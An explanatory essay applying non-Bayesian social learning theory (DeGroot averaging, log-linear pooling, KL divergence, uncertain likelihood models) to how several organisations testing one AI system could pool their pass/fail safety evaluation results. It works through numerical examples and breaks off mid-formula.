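# Non-Bayesian social learning as a model for pooling AI safety evaluation results

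## Evaluators, test outcomes and networks: the terms of the model

Non-Bayesian social learning is a theory of how the members of a network can reach a common belief about an unknown fact. Each member makes its own noisy observations and repeatedly averages its belief with those of the few others it hears from. Economists use the theory to study how opinions form in a society, and engineers use it to combine readings from many sensors. Organisations that test the same AI system are in a comparable position, since each has some results of its own and hears some of the others' conclusions. Applying the theory to these organisations is a proposal, as its theorems were developed with voters and sensors in mind.

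Suppose that five evaluators test one AI system before its release: the developer's safety team, two government institutes, a contractor and a university group. An evaluator, here, is any party that tests the system and exchanges beliefs with others. Each one sends the system requests that it ought to refuse, and records a pass if the system refuses and a fail if it helps. No evaluator sees another's raw results, though each hears what some of its colleagues have concluded. They want to choose between two hypotheses, a hypothesis being one entry on a fixed list of possible answers. Either the system fails about 30% of such tests, like known unsafe systems, or it fails about 10%, like known safe ones. (The percentages are illustrative.)

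### What one evaluator learns from its own tests

A likelihood model is the probability that an evaluator assigns to each test outcome if a given hypothesis is true. In the example, a fail has probability 0.3 if the system is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule in its odds form is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

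Each fail multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 3, and each pass multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. An evaluator that starts at even odds and sees three fails and seven passes ends at about 4.6 to 1, or a probability of 82%.

The same arithmetic shows that a clean record can mean little when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 roughly independent prompts on which a system never fails. If an unsafe system would fail on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the clean record cuts the odds of "unsafe" by a factor of about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts them by a factor of only about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence.

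Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that each test adds some amount of evidence to a running total. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average amount per test. For a true distribution P and a rival Q it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the system in the example is unsafe, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. Odds of 100 to 1 require a total of ln 100, or about 4.6, which takes roughly 30 tests on average. If the system is safe, the divergence is 0.116, and reaching the same odds that it is safe takes about 40 tests. At the lower of Kaur's two pairs of rates, it takes some 24,000 tests to reach 100 to 1 odds that an unsafe system is unsafe.

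The divergence is zero when both hypotheses predict the same outcomes. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that draws harmful output from both safe and unsafe systems 90% of the time. Its success rate is high, but its results don't change the odds that a system is safe. An evaluator's tests can be uninformative on one question and informative on another. An evaluator that tests only requests about biological weapons cannot separate two hypotheses that differ only in how the system handles requests about hacking, though another evaluator with different tests might.

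In *A General Framework for Distributed Inference with Uncertain Models*, Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2020) define the group's task as finding the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence, summed over all members, from the distributions that generate their observations. They assume that exactly one hypothesis fits best for every member at once. Some members, on their own, may find several hypotheses equally good, which is the reason for pooling.

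### Who hears whom, and how averaging leads to agreement

A link in the network means that one evaluator regularly sees another's current belief, and links can run one way. Each evaluator assigns trust weights, which sum to one, to its own belief and to those of its neighbours, the evaluators it hears from. The network is strongly connected if a chain of links leads from every evaluator to every other. Five evaluators in a ring, each hearing only the next, form a strongly connected network. If one of the five is the developer, and it publishes its conclusions but reads nobody else's, the network is not strongly connected, because the other four's findings cannot reach the developer.

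The simplest version of the model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, has no new tests. In each round, every member replaces its belief with the weighted arithmetic mean of the beliefs it sees, including its own. For example, three evaluators, A, B and C, might start with beliefs of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.70 that the system is unsafe. A gives its own belief a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. B and C each give a weight of 0.5 to their own belief and 0.5 to A's.

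| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Limit | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In round 1, A's new belief is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.32. The plain average of the starting beliefs is 0.60, yet the group ends at 0.37. B and C, who thought the system was probably unsafe, end up agreeing with A that it is probably safe. Regardless of whether A ran better tests, A's starting belief counts for five-sevenths of the result and the others' for one-seventh each, because B and C listen to A much more than A listens to them.

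The group would have settled on a different answer, 0.60, if each evaluator had kept half its weight for itself and given a quarter to each colleague. Those weights are doubly stochastic, meaning that every row and every column sums to one in a table of who trusts whom, so all three evaluators would have had equal influence.

In *Social Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Sadler sketches why the beliefs must converge. Each new belief is an average of old ones, so the highest belief in the group can never rise and the lowest can never fall. In a strongly connected network, every member's belief eventually influences every other member's, so the gap between highest and lowest shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every few rounds. The one exception is that two evaluators who each fully adopt the other's last belief will swap beliefs forever. Giving a little weight to their own beliefs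 prevents this.

The accuracy of the consensus depends partly on how influence is distributed. If the three starting beliefs are independent, unbiased estimates with equal error, the error variance of the consensus is proportional to the sum of the squared influences. That sum is 0.33 with equal influence and 0.55 with the weights in the table, so the consensus under those weights is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent estimates. Sadler's slides also include a 2010 theorem by Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson that, as such a group grows without limit, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

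### Double counting, and what "non-Bayesian" means

Averaging beliefs is a crude way to combine evidence. Suppose three evaluators have each run ten tests and each has reached odds of 4.6 to 1, or a probability of 82%, that the system is unsafe. If their tests are independent, the combined results justify odds of about 100 to 1, or 99%, but the average of their beliefs is still 82%.

Bayes' rule would do better, and it is easy to apply in the first exchange. Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* that each member can add up its neighbours' log-likelihood ratios, because nobody has yet influenced anybody else. In later rounds, the same evidence can be counted twice. Suppose the contractor reports its odds of 4.6 to 1 to both government institutes, which have run no tests yet and pass the figure on to the developer. If the developer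 multiplies the two reports, it gets odds of more than 21 to 1 from a single set of ten tests.

This is double counting. In a second form, which engineers call data incest, a member's own earlier belief comes back through others and looks like new support. People seem prone to such mistakes. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. In this model, a person's influence on the group depends on connections as well as accuracy.

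To avoid double counting, a Bayesian evaluator has to work out which evidence is already included in each report. Hązła and colleagues proved that this calculation is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Approximation does not help, because it is hard even to tell whether the correct belief is near-certainty in one state of the world or near-certainty in the other. A sequel, *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018), proves a stronger result for the case where members announce only which state they think more likely. The problem is then PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. The sequel also mentions an exception, a model with normally distributed observations, in which the calculation is quick.

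These results describe the worst case, and a group of five evaluators is far from it. If each runs ten pass/fail tests, there are only about 161,000 possible combinations of failure counts, which a computer can check in moments. For a group this small, the more serious obstacle is what its members don't know. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, observe that a Bayesian member who does not know the network, or how other members' observations relate to the truth, must form beliefs about those things too. The developer would have to know who talks to the contractor and how well the contractor's tests separate safe systems from unsafe ones. If all five could put their raw outcomes into one file, they would avoid these problems and could simply multiply the fifty likelihood ratios together, once each. The theory is for groups whose members share their conclusions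 but not the underlying results.

"Non-Bayesian" here means that evaluators treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a sufficient summary of everything those neighbours know, and ignore how they came to hold them. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie call this shortcut imperfect recall in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2017). Evaluators still apply Bayes' rule to their own observations, so in each round they pool their neighbours' beliefs and update on their own new result. The pooling can use a weighted arithmetic mean, which makes it a DeGroot-type rule, or a weighted geometric mean, which makes it a log-linear rule. The main difference from DeGroot's original model is that evaluators keep receiving new results, which allows even a small group to learn the truth under certain conditions on the network and the tests.

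Hare and colleagues write that non-Bayesian learning avoids double counting with this shortcut, while *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) lists the overweighting of some observations among the method's limitations. Both descriptions are fair. Because the weights sum to one, an evaluator that already believes 82% and hears 82% from two colleagues stays at 82%, so hearing the same evidence repeated cannot inflate its confidence. But it would also stay at 82% if the colleagues had independent evidence, and the results of a well-connected evaluator still get too much weight.

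### From the theory to AI evaluation

Most of the theory's terms carry over directly.

| Term in the theory | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Agent | Evaluator |
| State of the world | The hypothesis that is true of the system under test |
| Signal | The outcome of one test, or of one batch of tests |
| Likelihood model | The failure rate that an evaluator expects on its own tests under each hypothesis |
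| Prior evidence | Reference data: earlier results on systems whose category the evaluator already knows |
| Belief | The score that an evaluator currently gives a hypothesis, a probability if its likelihood models are exact |
| Link | A channel through which one evaluator regularly sees another's belief |
| Weight | How much that belief counts in the evaluator's own average |

Signals are noisy even when the test stays the same. In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each of several language models ten times on four capability benchmarks, with small changes in the settings. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the standard deviation of a single model's scores averaged 1.67 points, compared with 0.91 across the top ten models on the official leaderboard. A single model's scores also varied more than those of the top ten models on two of the other three benchmarks.

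Reference data are harder to come by. To decide what failure rate marks an unsafe system, an evaluator needs results from systems that it already knows to be safe or unsafe. It could compare earlier systems that caused serious harm in use with those that did not. It could also use models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw, so that their category is certain. But new systems may fail in ways that old ones did not, and a planted flaw may not look like one that arises by accident. Hare and colleagues note that collecting such data is costly, and that an evaluator who estimates its likelihood model from a small amount can end up certain of a false hypothesis.

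Most related research gives AI a different role in the network. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), the members are themselves language models, and influence concentrates on a few sources regardless of what the visible links suggest. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds an AI system that summarises everyone's beliefs and feeds the summary back to them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is closer to safety evaluation. It uses language models as experts that estimate probabilities over several rounds, seeing a summary of the earlier rounds each time. The scheme of Yang and colleagues does have several evaluators test one model, but each must lock in its score before seeing anyone else's, which rules out the exchange that social learning depends on.

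### Settling, agreeing and being right

Three questions about such a group are easy to confuse: whether each evaluator's belief settles down, whether the evaluators agree, and whether they are right. *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (Bu, Melatos and Evans, 2025) describes a simulation in which the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no. The simulation resembles the evaluation problem because its students are trying to work out how proficient an AI tool is. Students who use the tool update on their marks by Bayes' rule. Then all students shift their beliefs towards those of classmates they trust and away from those of classmates they distrust.

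When everyone trusted everyone, all the students found the tool's true proficiency. But if even one student held a fixed, wrong belief, the others wavered indefinitely between the wrong value and the right one. When everyone distrusted everyone, each student's belief settled, but only a minority settled on the true value.

Consensus means that all evaluators' beliefs approach the same value. Identification is the stronger outcome, in which they jointly accept the true hypothesis and reject every false one. Five evaluators can easily reach consensus without identification. Suppose the system is unsafe and fails 30% of tests, but all five use the same faulty grader, which marks half of the fails as passes. Each then sees a failure rate of 15%, which is closer in KL divergence to the 10% of a safe system than to the 30% of an unsafe one. After about 94 tests, a typical evaluator who started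 from even odds would put the odds that the system is safe at 100 to 1, and the other four would agree.

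## Evaluators who know their likelihood models exactly

In the example of the faulty grader, all five evaluators went wrong because their likelihood models no longer fitted what they saw. If every evaluator's likelihood models are exact, fairly crude averaging lets the whole group find the truth, even when no member could find it alone. This is the classical result of the theory, and Jadbabaie and colleagues published an early version in 2012.

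### Averaging probabilities: the 2012 rule

In each round, an evaluator runs a test and updates its own belief by Bayes' rule. It then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of this updated belief and the beliefs that its neighbours held at the end of the previous round:

$$\mu^i_{t+1}(\theta)=a_{ii}\,\mathrm{BU}^i_{t+1}(\theta)+\sum_{j\neq i}a_{ij}\,\mu^j_t(\theta)$$

Here μ is evaluator i's belief in hypothesis θ, BU is that belief after the Bayesian update, and the a's are trust weights. For example, three evaluators might all start at 50% that the system is unsafe, each giving a weight of one-half to itself and one-quarter to each colleague. If one of them sees a fail, Bayes' rule raises its belief to 75%, and averaging then lowers it to 62.5%.

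Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that every evaluator's belief in the true hypothesis approaches 100%, with probability one, under four conditions:

- The network is strongly connected.
- Every evaluator gives some weight to its own updated belief.
- At least one evaluator starts with a belief above zero in the true hypothesis.
- For every false hypothesis, at least one evaluator's tests can tell it from the true one.

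The group learns the truth however influence is distributed among its members, even if the most influential have the least informative tests. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, no new results arrive, so an influential member's error stays in the consensus forever.

As results keep arriving, each evaluator eventually predicts its own next results correctly. It can do this only if it has stopped believing every hypothesis that predicts a different failure rate from the one it sees. But it keeps averaging in its neighbours' beliefs, so its belief in such a hypothesis can stay at zero only if theirs fall to zero too. Rejection of a hypothesis therefore spreads from evaluators that can rule it out using their own results to those that cannot.

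Jadbabaie and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of seven members and eight hypotheses, one of which is true. Each member's observations can rule out only one false hypothesis, a different one for each member, so a member working alone would always have seven candidates left. Together, all seven learn the truth, though each hears from only one other member. The counterpart in AI evaluation would be seven specialists, each able to detect a different kind of dangerous behaviour.

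Learning can fail if a link runs only one way. In a version of another of their examples, a government institute has a test that reveals the truth in one run, but it gives a contractor's belief a weight of 0.2. The contractor has useless tests and listens to nobody, so its belief in the truth stays at 50%. The institute is then stuck at 90%, although one test would have made it certain if it had ignored the contractor.

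The group also loses any information that lies only in how its members' results relate to each other. Suppose two evaluators each run a test. Under one hypothesis the system always passes both tests or fails both, and under the other it always passes one and fails the other. If each evaluator sees a 50% failure rate under both hypotheses, neither ever learns anything about which is true, though anyone who could see both sets of raw results would know after one round. Molavi and Jadbabaie's *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning* shows that, under the 2012 rule, the group cannot reject a false hypothesis unless some member can tell it from the truth by its own observations.

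### Averaging log-odds: the log-linear rule

Most later work uses a geometric mean in place of the arithmetic one. Under the log-linear rule, an evaluator multiplies its neighbours' beliefs together, each raised to the power of its trust weight, and then multiplies by the likelihood of its own new result s:

$$\mu^i_t(\theta)\;\propto\;\ell^i(s^i_t\mid\theta)\prod_{j}\mu^j_{t-1}(\theta)^{a_{ij}}$$

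The product includes the evaluator's own previous belief, and the sign ∝ means that the evaluator rescales its beliefs to sum to one. In the example above, the evaluator that sees a fail now moves to 75%, because its new result counts in full. *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate, 2014) analyses a variant in which members update on their new observations first and average afterwards, but the order doesn't affect where the beliefs end up.

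A drawback of the geometric mean is that an evaluator that starts with a belief of exactly zero in the true hypothesis can veto it, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, and the zero then spreads through the network. The log-linear rule therefore needs every evaluator to start with a positive belief in the true hypothesis, while the 2012 rule needs only one.

### Why the beliefs converge

The proof for the log-linear rule is short, and it also gives the speed of learning. Take the true hypothesis θ\* and one false hypothesis θ. Let x be an evaluator's log-odds in favour of θ\* over θ, and let y be the log-likelihood ratio of its latest result. In logarithms, the geometric mean becomes a weighted sum, and the rescaling cancels out:

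$$x^i_t=y^i_t+\sum_j a_{ij}\,x^j_{t-1}$$

If everyone starts from even odds, substituting this equation into itself again and again turns the log-odds into a sum over all past results:

$$x_t=y_t+A\,y_{t-1}+A^2y_{t-2}+\dots+A^{t-1}y_1$$

In this line, x and y list the values for all m evaluators, and A is the matrix of trust weights. Entry (i, j) of A^k is the weight of a result from evaluator j in evaluator i's log-odds k rounds later.

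This is where the network matters. If it is strongly connected and every evaluator gives itself some weight, the rows of A^k become more and more alike, for the same reason that DeGroot's averaging ends in agreement. If the weights are also doubly stochastic, the columns sum to one as well, so every entry has to approach 1/m. For three evaluators who give themselves one-half and each colleague one-quarter, this takes only a few rounds:

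| Rounds since the test | Weight of the result for the evaluator that ran it | Weight for each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Except for the most recent results, everyone's log-odds therefore contain about one-third of the evidence from every result anyone has obtained. The departures from one-third shrink by a factor of four each round. If no outcome has zero probability under any hypothesis, the evidence from a single result is limited, so the departures add up to a bounded total. That total becomes negligible relative to the evidence accumulated over many rounds.

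Dividing the log-odds by the number of rounds leaves each evaluator's average log-likelihood ratio so far, averaged again over the group. If each evaluator's results are independent from one round to the next, the law of large numbers applies, and its average approaches the expected value. If its likelihood models are exact, that expected value is the KL divergence between the outcomes it would see under θ\* and under θ. Therefore

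$$\frac{x^i_t}{t}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac1m\sum_{j}D_{KL}\!\left(P^j_{\theta^*}\,\|\,P^j_{\theta}\right)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is positive for any evaluator whose tests can distinguish θ from the truth, so one such evaluator makes the network average of the divergences positive. Everyone's log-odds against θ then grow without limit, and belief in θ shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to that average. If there are several false hypotheses, the group takes longest to reject the one with the smallest average.

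When the likelihood models are not exact, the same calculation leads to the hypothesis with the smallest total divergence from the data. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, prove this for groups in which no hypothesis fits anyone's observations perfectly. In their example, one member finds hypotheses 1 and 2 equally good, another finds 2 and 3 equally good, and together they settle on 2. Whether a group settles on the right hypothesis depends on the errors in its models, and models estimated from a few reference results can be wrong by chance.

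Nedić and colleagues also assume that observations are independent across members, as do Molavi and colleagues. None of the steps above requires this, and both Jadbabaie and colleagues and Lalitha and colleagues allow results from the same round to be correlated. The assumption matters for calculating the group's total evidence, which, if the evaluators' results are independent, is the sum of the divergences, or m times the average. An evaluator who knew the size of the group could then multiply its log-odds by m and come close to what a Bayesian with all the raw results would believe. If the evaluators had used overlapping test items, this correction would count some of the evidence more than once.

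### Three evaluators, one useful test

Suppose that three evaluators use the half-and-quarter weights above, and that the system is in fact unsafe. One evaluator's tests have the usual failure rates of 30% and 10%, which give a KL divergence of 0.154. The other two evaluators' tests cannot distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones, so their divergence is zero and the group's average is 0.051. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1, or log-odds of about 6.9, would take the informative evaluator about 45 rounds alone and the group about 135.

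On average, the informative evaluator reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 around round 132, and its two colleagues reach them soon after, around round 136. Without the exchange, the colleagues would have stayed at even odds forever. The exchange slows the informative evaluator, because it keeps averaging its evidence with beliefs that lag behind its own.

The delay occurs because the log-linear rule, with weights that sum to one, counts only a third of the evidence, measured in log-odds. After 135 rounds, the informative evaluator's raw results typically support odds of about a billion to one, but the three evaluators' beliefs correspond to odds of only about a thousand to one. For a decision about releasing an AI system, this underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it could hold up a safe release or leave a dangerous system in use for longer.

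If all three evaluators had equally good, independent tests, the average divergence would be 0.154 and the group would need about 45 rounds, the same as any one of them alone. Pooling would still make the outcome more reliable, because it would reduce the standard deviation of each evaluator's log-odds after 45 rounds from about 4.1 to about 2.5. At 4.1, an unlucky run of results could easily leave a lone evaluator undecided.

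Lalitha and colleagues prove that a group learns faster by averaging log-odds than by averaging probabilities, as the 2012 rule does. In this example, once the group is nearly sure, the 2012 rule with the same weights adds only about 0.0028 to the log-odds per round, roughly one-eighteenth of the log-linear rate. This is because an arithmetic mean of small numbers depends mostly on the largest. If one evaluator gives a false hypothesis a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 1%. Evaluators with poor tests therefore slow the group's learning much more under the 2012 rule.

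These rates describe the long run. *A Tutorial on Distributed (Non-Bayesian) Learning* (2016) gives a bound for a finite number of rounds, which adds two delays to the exponential decline. One comes from random variation in the results and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The other is fixed over the rounds, but rises with the logarithm of the group's size and with the time information takes to spread. In the example, differences between the evaluators shrink to a quarter of their size each round. In a ring of five, where each evaluator gives half its weight to itself and half to the next, they shrink only to about 81%. With doubly stochastic weights, the shape of the network affects only the early rounds, so the ring eventually learns as fast as a group in which everyone hears everyone.

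### Unequal weights and missing links

If the weights are not doubly stochastic, the rows of A^k still become alike, but the entries in each row approach the evaluators' influences, which also determine the consensus in DeGroot's model, instead of 1/m. Lalitha and colleagues prove that the rate of learning is then the average of the KL divergences weighted by influence.

The weights in the earlier DeGroot example gave evaluator A an influence of five-sevenths, and B and C one-seventh each. The group reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 in about 63 rounds if A has the only informative test, but takes about 315 if B has it, even though the evidence and everyone's skill in interpreting it are the same.

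Jadbabaie and Molavi show in *Foundations of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* that a group learns faster when its best-informed members have the most influence, provided that members' observations differ only in quality. When each member has some information that the group cannot do without, learning is faster with the best-informed members at the edge of the network, where they have the least influence. Suppose that only A can reject one false hypothesis, with a divergence of 0.3, and only B can reject another, with a divergence of 0.1. With equal influence, the group rejects the harder hypothesis at a rate of 0.05. Tripling A's influence relative to B's cuts this to 0.025, while tripling B's raises it to 0.075. In a group of specialist AI evaluators, the one with the weakest test may therefore deserve the most weight if nobody else can detect the danger it tests for.

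If the developer listens to nobody, it ends up with all of the long-run influence and the other four evaluators have none. They then can't become sure of anything that the developer's own tests do not show. Lalitha and colleagues simulate a similar case with two members and four hypotheses in a two-by-two grid. One member's observations reveal only the column of the true hypothesis, and the other's reveal only the row. When both members listen to each other, both find the truth. When the member who knows the column stops listening, neither member finds the truth. The member who knows the row still gets half of its log-odds in each round from a colleague who cannot tell the rows apart, so its earlier evidence keeps losing weight and its belief fluctuates.

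Some irregularities do little harm. Two members who fully adopt each other's last belief would swap beliefs forever in DeGroot's model, but with new observations they both learn the truth, with larger fluctuations on the way. Nedić and colleagues let the links change from round to round. The group still learns the truth if the combined links in every block of some fixed number of rounds connect everyone, and if the weights stay doubly stochastic and do not become vanishingly small. An institute and a contractor that speak only once a month can therefore pool their evidence. Members may also go some rounds without a new observation, in which case their divergence counts in proportion to how often they have one. If the informative evaluator in the example tested in half the rounds, the group would need about 270 rounds instead of 135.

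Nedić and colleagues also describe a simple way to give all evaluators equal influence if every link runs both ways. Two linked evaluators give each other a weight of 1/(2(n + 1)), where n is the larger of their two neighbour counts, and each evaluator keeps its remaining weight for itself. If four evaluators talk only to a fifth, every link has a weight of 0.1, so the fifth keeps 0.6 for itself and the others keep 0.9. All five then have equal influence, and none of them needs to know the whole network.

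### Where the log-linear form comes from

The log-linear rule might look like an arbitrary choice that happens to make the proof easy. Molavi and colleagues, in the paper that *Econometrica* published in March 2018, derive it from four assumptions about how people combine their neighbours' beliefs. One is imperfect recall, the shortcut of using only the neighbours' current beliefs. The other three are:

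- **Label neutrality.** Renaming the hypotheses makes no difference to how an evaluator pools beliefs.
- **Monotonicity.** If a neighbour's belief in a hypothesis rises, and its belief in every other hypothesis stays the same or falls, the evaluator's belief in that hypothesis rises too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Ruling out some hypotheses before pooling gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards.

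In one example, an AI system is either safe, unsafe on biology, or unsafe on hacking. One evaluator gives these hypotheses probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Both then learn that the system is not unsafe on hacking. If they had already pooled their beliefs by a simple average, the odds of "safe" over "unsafe on biology" would be 35 to 20, or 1.75. If they each update on this first and then average, the odds are 1.4. A geometric mean gives about 1.41 in either order.

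Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the pooled log-odds between two hypotheses depend only on the neighbours' log-odds between the same two. Label neutrality means that the same pooling function applies to every pair. For any three hypotheses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C. This must also hold for the pooled log-odds, so the pooling function must be additive, and the only continuous additive functions are weighted sums. Monotonicity makes the weights positive. The argument requires at least three hypotheses, because with only two there is no irrelevant alternative.

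Molavi and colleagues also derive the arithmetic rule, by replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition they call separability. Under separability, an evaluator's pooled belief in a hypothesis depends only on its neighbours' beliefs in that hypothesis. The choice between the two rules thus depends on whether evaluators should compare hypotheses in pairs or judge each one separately. Comparing pairs seems better for evaluators who expect to eliminate hypotheses as they go.

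The four assumptions leave open the size of the weights, but learning depends on it. Molavi and colleagues prove that learning is certain if the weights in each row sum to one and do not change. If they sum to more than one, old evidence counts for more each time it goes round the network, and the whole group may become certain of a false hypothesis. With a sum of 1.1, a result from ten rounds ago counts about 2.6 times as much as today's. Adding up everyone's log-odds is correct in the first exchange, but in a group of three it makes each row sum to three. If the weights sum to less than one, old evidence fades and nobody becomes certain. With a sum of 0.9, the log-odds in the example would level off at an average of about 0.51, or odds of 1.7 to 1.

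Evaluators may also give each other less weight over time. Molavi and colleagues show that the group still learns at an exponential rate if these weights fade more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If they fade much faster, evaluators without informative tests may stay uncertain forever. The limit on how fast the weights can fade is stricter when information has to pass through many evaluators.

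### Evaluators with different and changing rules

Real evaluators are unlikely to agree on a formula for combining what they hear. One institute might take a plain average, while a contractor gives the most weight to whoever has the strongest doubts, and both might change their rules after a meeting. In October 2026, Oukaci and colleagues proved that all members still learn the truth when each uses its own rule and changes it over time, provided the changes follow a plan that does not depend on the observations.

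The result from Oukaci and colleagues covers a family of averages that includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. A harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, and small numbers dominate it. For the two evaluators who give a false hypothesis 0.1% and 10%, it is about 0.2%. Molavi and colleagues had already shown that a group with fixed rules can learn with any of these means, and that averages outside the range from harmonic to arithmetic can fail. Oukaci and colleagues keep to the same range, and also require that the network stays fixed and that nobody stops listening too quickly.

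They show that each of these rules is equivalent to a log-linear rule whose weights shift with the members' current beliefs. For example, a member who uses an arithmetic mean behaves like a log-linear member who gives extra weight to whichever neighbour believes most strongly in the hypothesis. The choice of rule therefore affects how fast the members learn but not what they eventually conclude.

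The choice of mean can greatly affect how fast a group learns. If members' attention to others fades to zero, but not too quickly, a group that uses harmonic means rejects each false hypothesis at least as fast as its best-informed member would alone. Under the same conditions, a group that uses arithmetic means learns no faster than its worst-informed member would alone, and a single member with useless observations makes everyone learn slower than exponentially. In the example of the three evaluators, harmonic averaging would eventually bring all three up to the informative test's rate of 0.154 per round.

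Oukaci and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers deciding whether a project is viable. The engineers can detect only technical problems, the economists can detect only excessive costs, and the managers can detect both, but weakly. For technical problems, the divergence is 0.339 for an engineer and 0.12 on average across the committee. In some simulations, the members met in round 10 and all switched to the harmonic mean. Over 300 runs of each scenario, the committees that met lost their remaining doubts faster than those that did not, although the meeting supplied no new evidence.

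Oukaci and colleagues also prove an upper limit on learning speed for every rule in the family. No member of the group can learn faster than an imaginary member who in each round receives whichever observation in the group most favours the truth. This limit can be loose. For the three evaluators it is about 0.33 per round, more than twice what a Bayesian with all the raw results could achieve.

The case for harmonic averaging depends heavily on exact likelihood models. Harmonic averaging is fast because everyone follows whoever most doubts a hypothesis, and with exact models the strongest doubts are eventually about false hypotheses. An evaluator with a faulty grader may doubt the true hypothesis just as strongly, and its colleagues would still follow it. Oukaci and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when the likelihood models are wrong.

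## An evaluator whose likelihood model comes from few reference results

Evaluators of AI systems rarely have the exact likelihood models that the classical results require. An evaluator may have only ten test results from a system that later turned out to be unsafe, and must estimate from these how often unsafe systems fail its tests. Errors in that estimate can mislead even an evaluator that works alone.

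### Labelled dice

Uribe, Hare and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models over Time-Varying Directed Graphs*, illustrate the problem with dice. A player receives four labelled dice, each loaded differently, and may roll each a limited number of times, possibly some more than others. The player then receives an unlabelled die and rolls it to work out which of the four it matches. A few rolls of the labelled dice can give misleading estimates of their probabilities, whereas unlimited rolls would reveal the exact probabilities and leave the player with an ordinary choice between known hypotheses.

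In AI evaluation, a labelled die stands for a category of system, such as "unsafe", and the tallies are the reference data. The unlabelled die is the new system. In a pass/fail test, each die has two faces. An evaluator can often test a new system as many times as it likes, but known unsafe systems may no longer be available.

Suppose an evaluator has ten reference results from a known unsafe system and ten from a known safe one. The true failure rates are 30% and 10%, as before, but the evaluator does not know these rates.

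### Treating an estimate as exact

The simplest approach is to estimate each failure rate from the reference data and treat the estimate as exact. Uribe and colleagues add one to each count before dividing, so no outcome has an estimated probability of zero. With r failures in R reference tests, the estimated failure rate is (r + 1)/(R + 2).

By bad luck, the known unsafe system might fail five of its ten tests. A system with a 30% failure rate fails five or more out of ten about 15% of the time. If the known safe system fails one, the two estimates are 50% and 17%. Suppose the evaluator then tests a new unsafe system, which fails 30% of the time. Neither estimate matches that rate, but 17% is closer in KL divergence, at 0.054 compared with 0.082. Each test therefore adds 0.028 on average to the log-odds that the system is safe. An evaluator that started at even odds typically reaches odds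 of 100 to 1 that the system is safe after about 165 tests, and more than a trillion to 1 after 1,000.

Uribe and colleagues prove that, in general, the evaluator's belief in the true hypothesis has a positive probability of falling to zero for some finite amounts of reference data. In the example, that probability is about 22% if the new system is unsafe. In a further 12% of cases, the two reference systems happen to fail equally often, so the evaluator has identical models of "safe" and "unsafe" and stays at even odds however many tests it runs.

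### Averaging over the possible failure rates

The evaluator in this example treats 50% as a fact, although ten results are compatible with a wide range of failure rates. A Bayesian evaluator would keep the whole range. It could start with a uniform prior, under which every failure rate q between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and update it on the reference data. After r fails in R tests, the plausibility of each rate is

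$$f(q\mid r)=\frac{q^{r}(1-q)^{R-r}}{B(r+1,\,R-r+1)}$$

where B is the beta function, which makes the total equal to one. For whole numbers, B(a + 1, b + 1) = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Statisticians call this a beta distribution, and its equivalent for tests with more than two outcomes a Dirichlet distribution. It narrows around the true rate as reference data accumulate.

To find the probability of its new results under the hypothesis, the evaluator calculates their probability for each possible q and averages, weighting each q by its plausibility. The answer is the posterior predictive probability. For a particular sequence of t new results that includes n fails, it is

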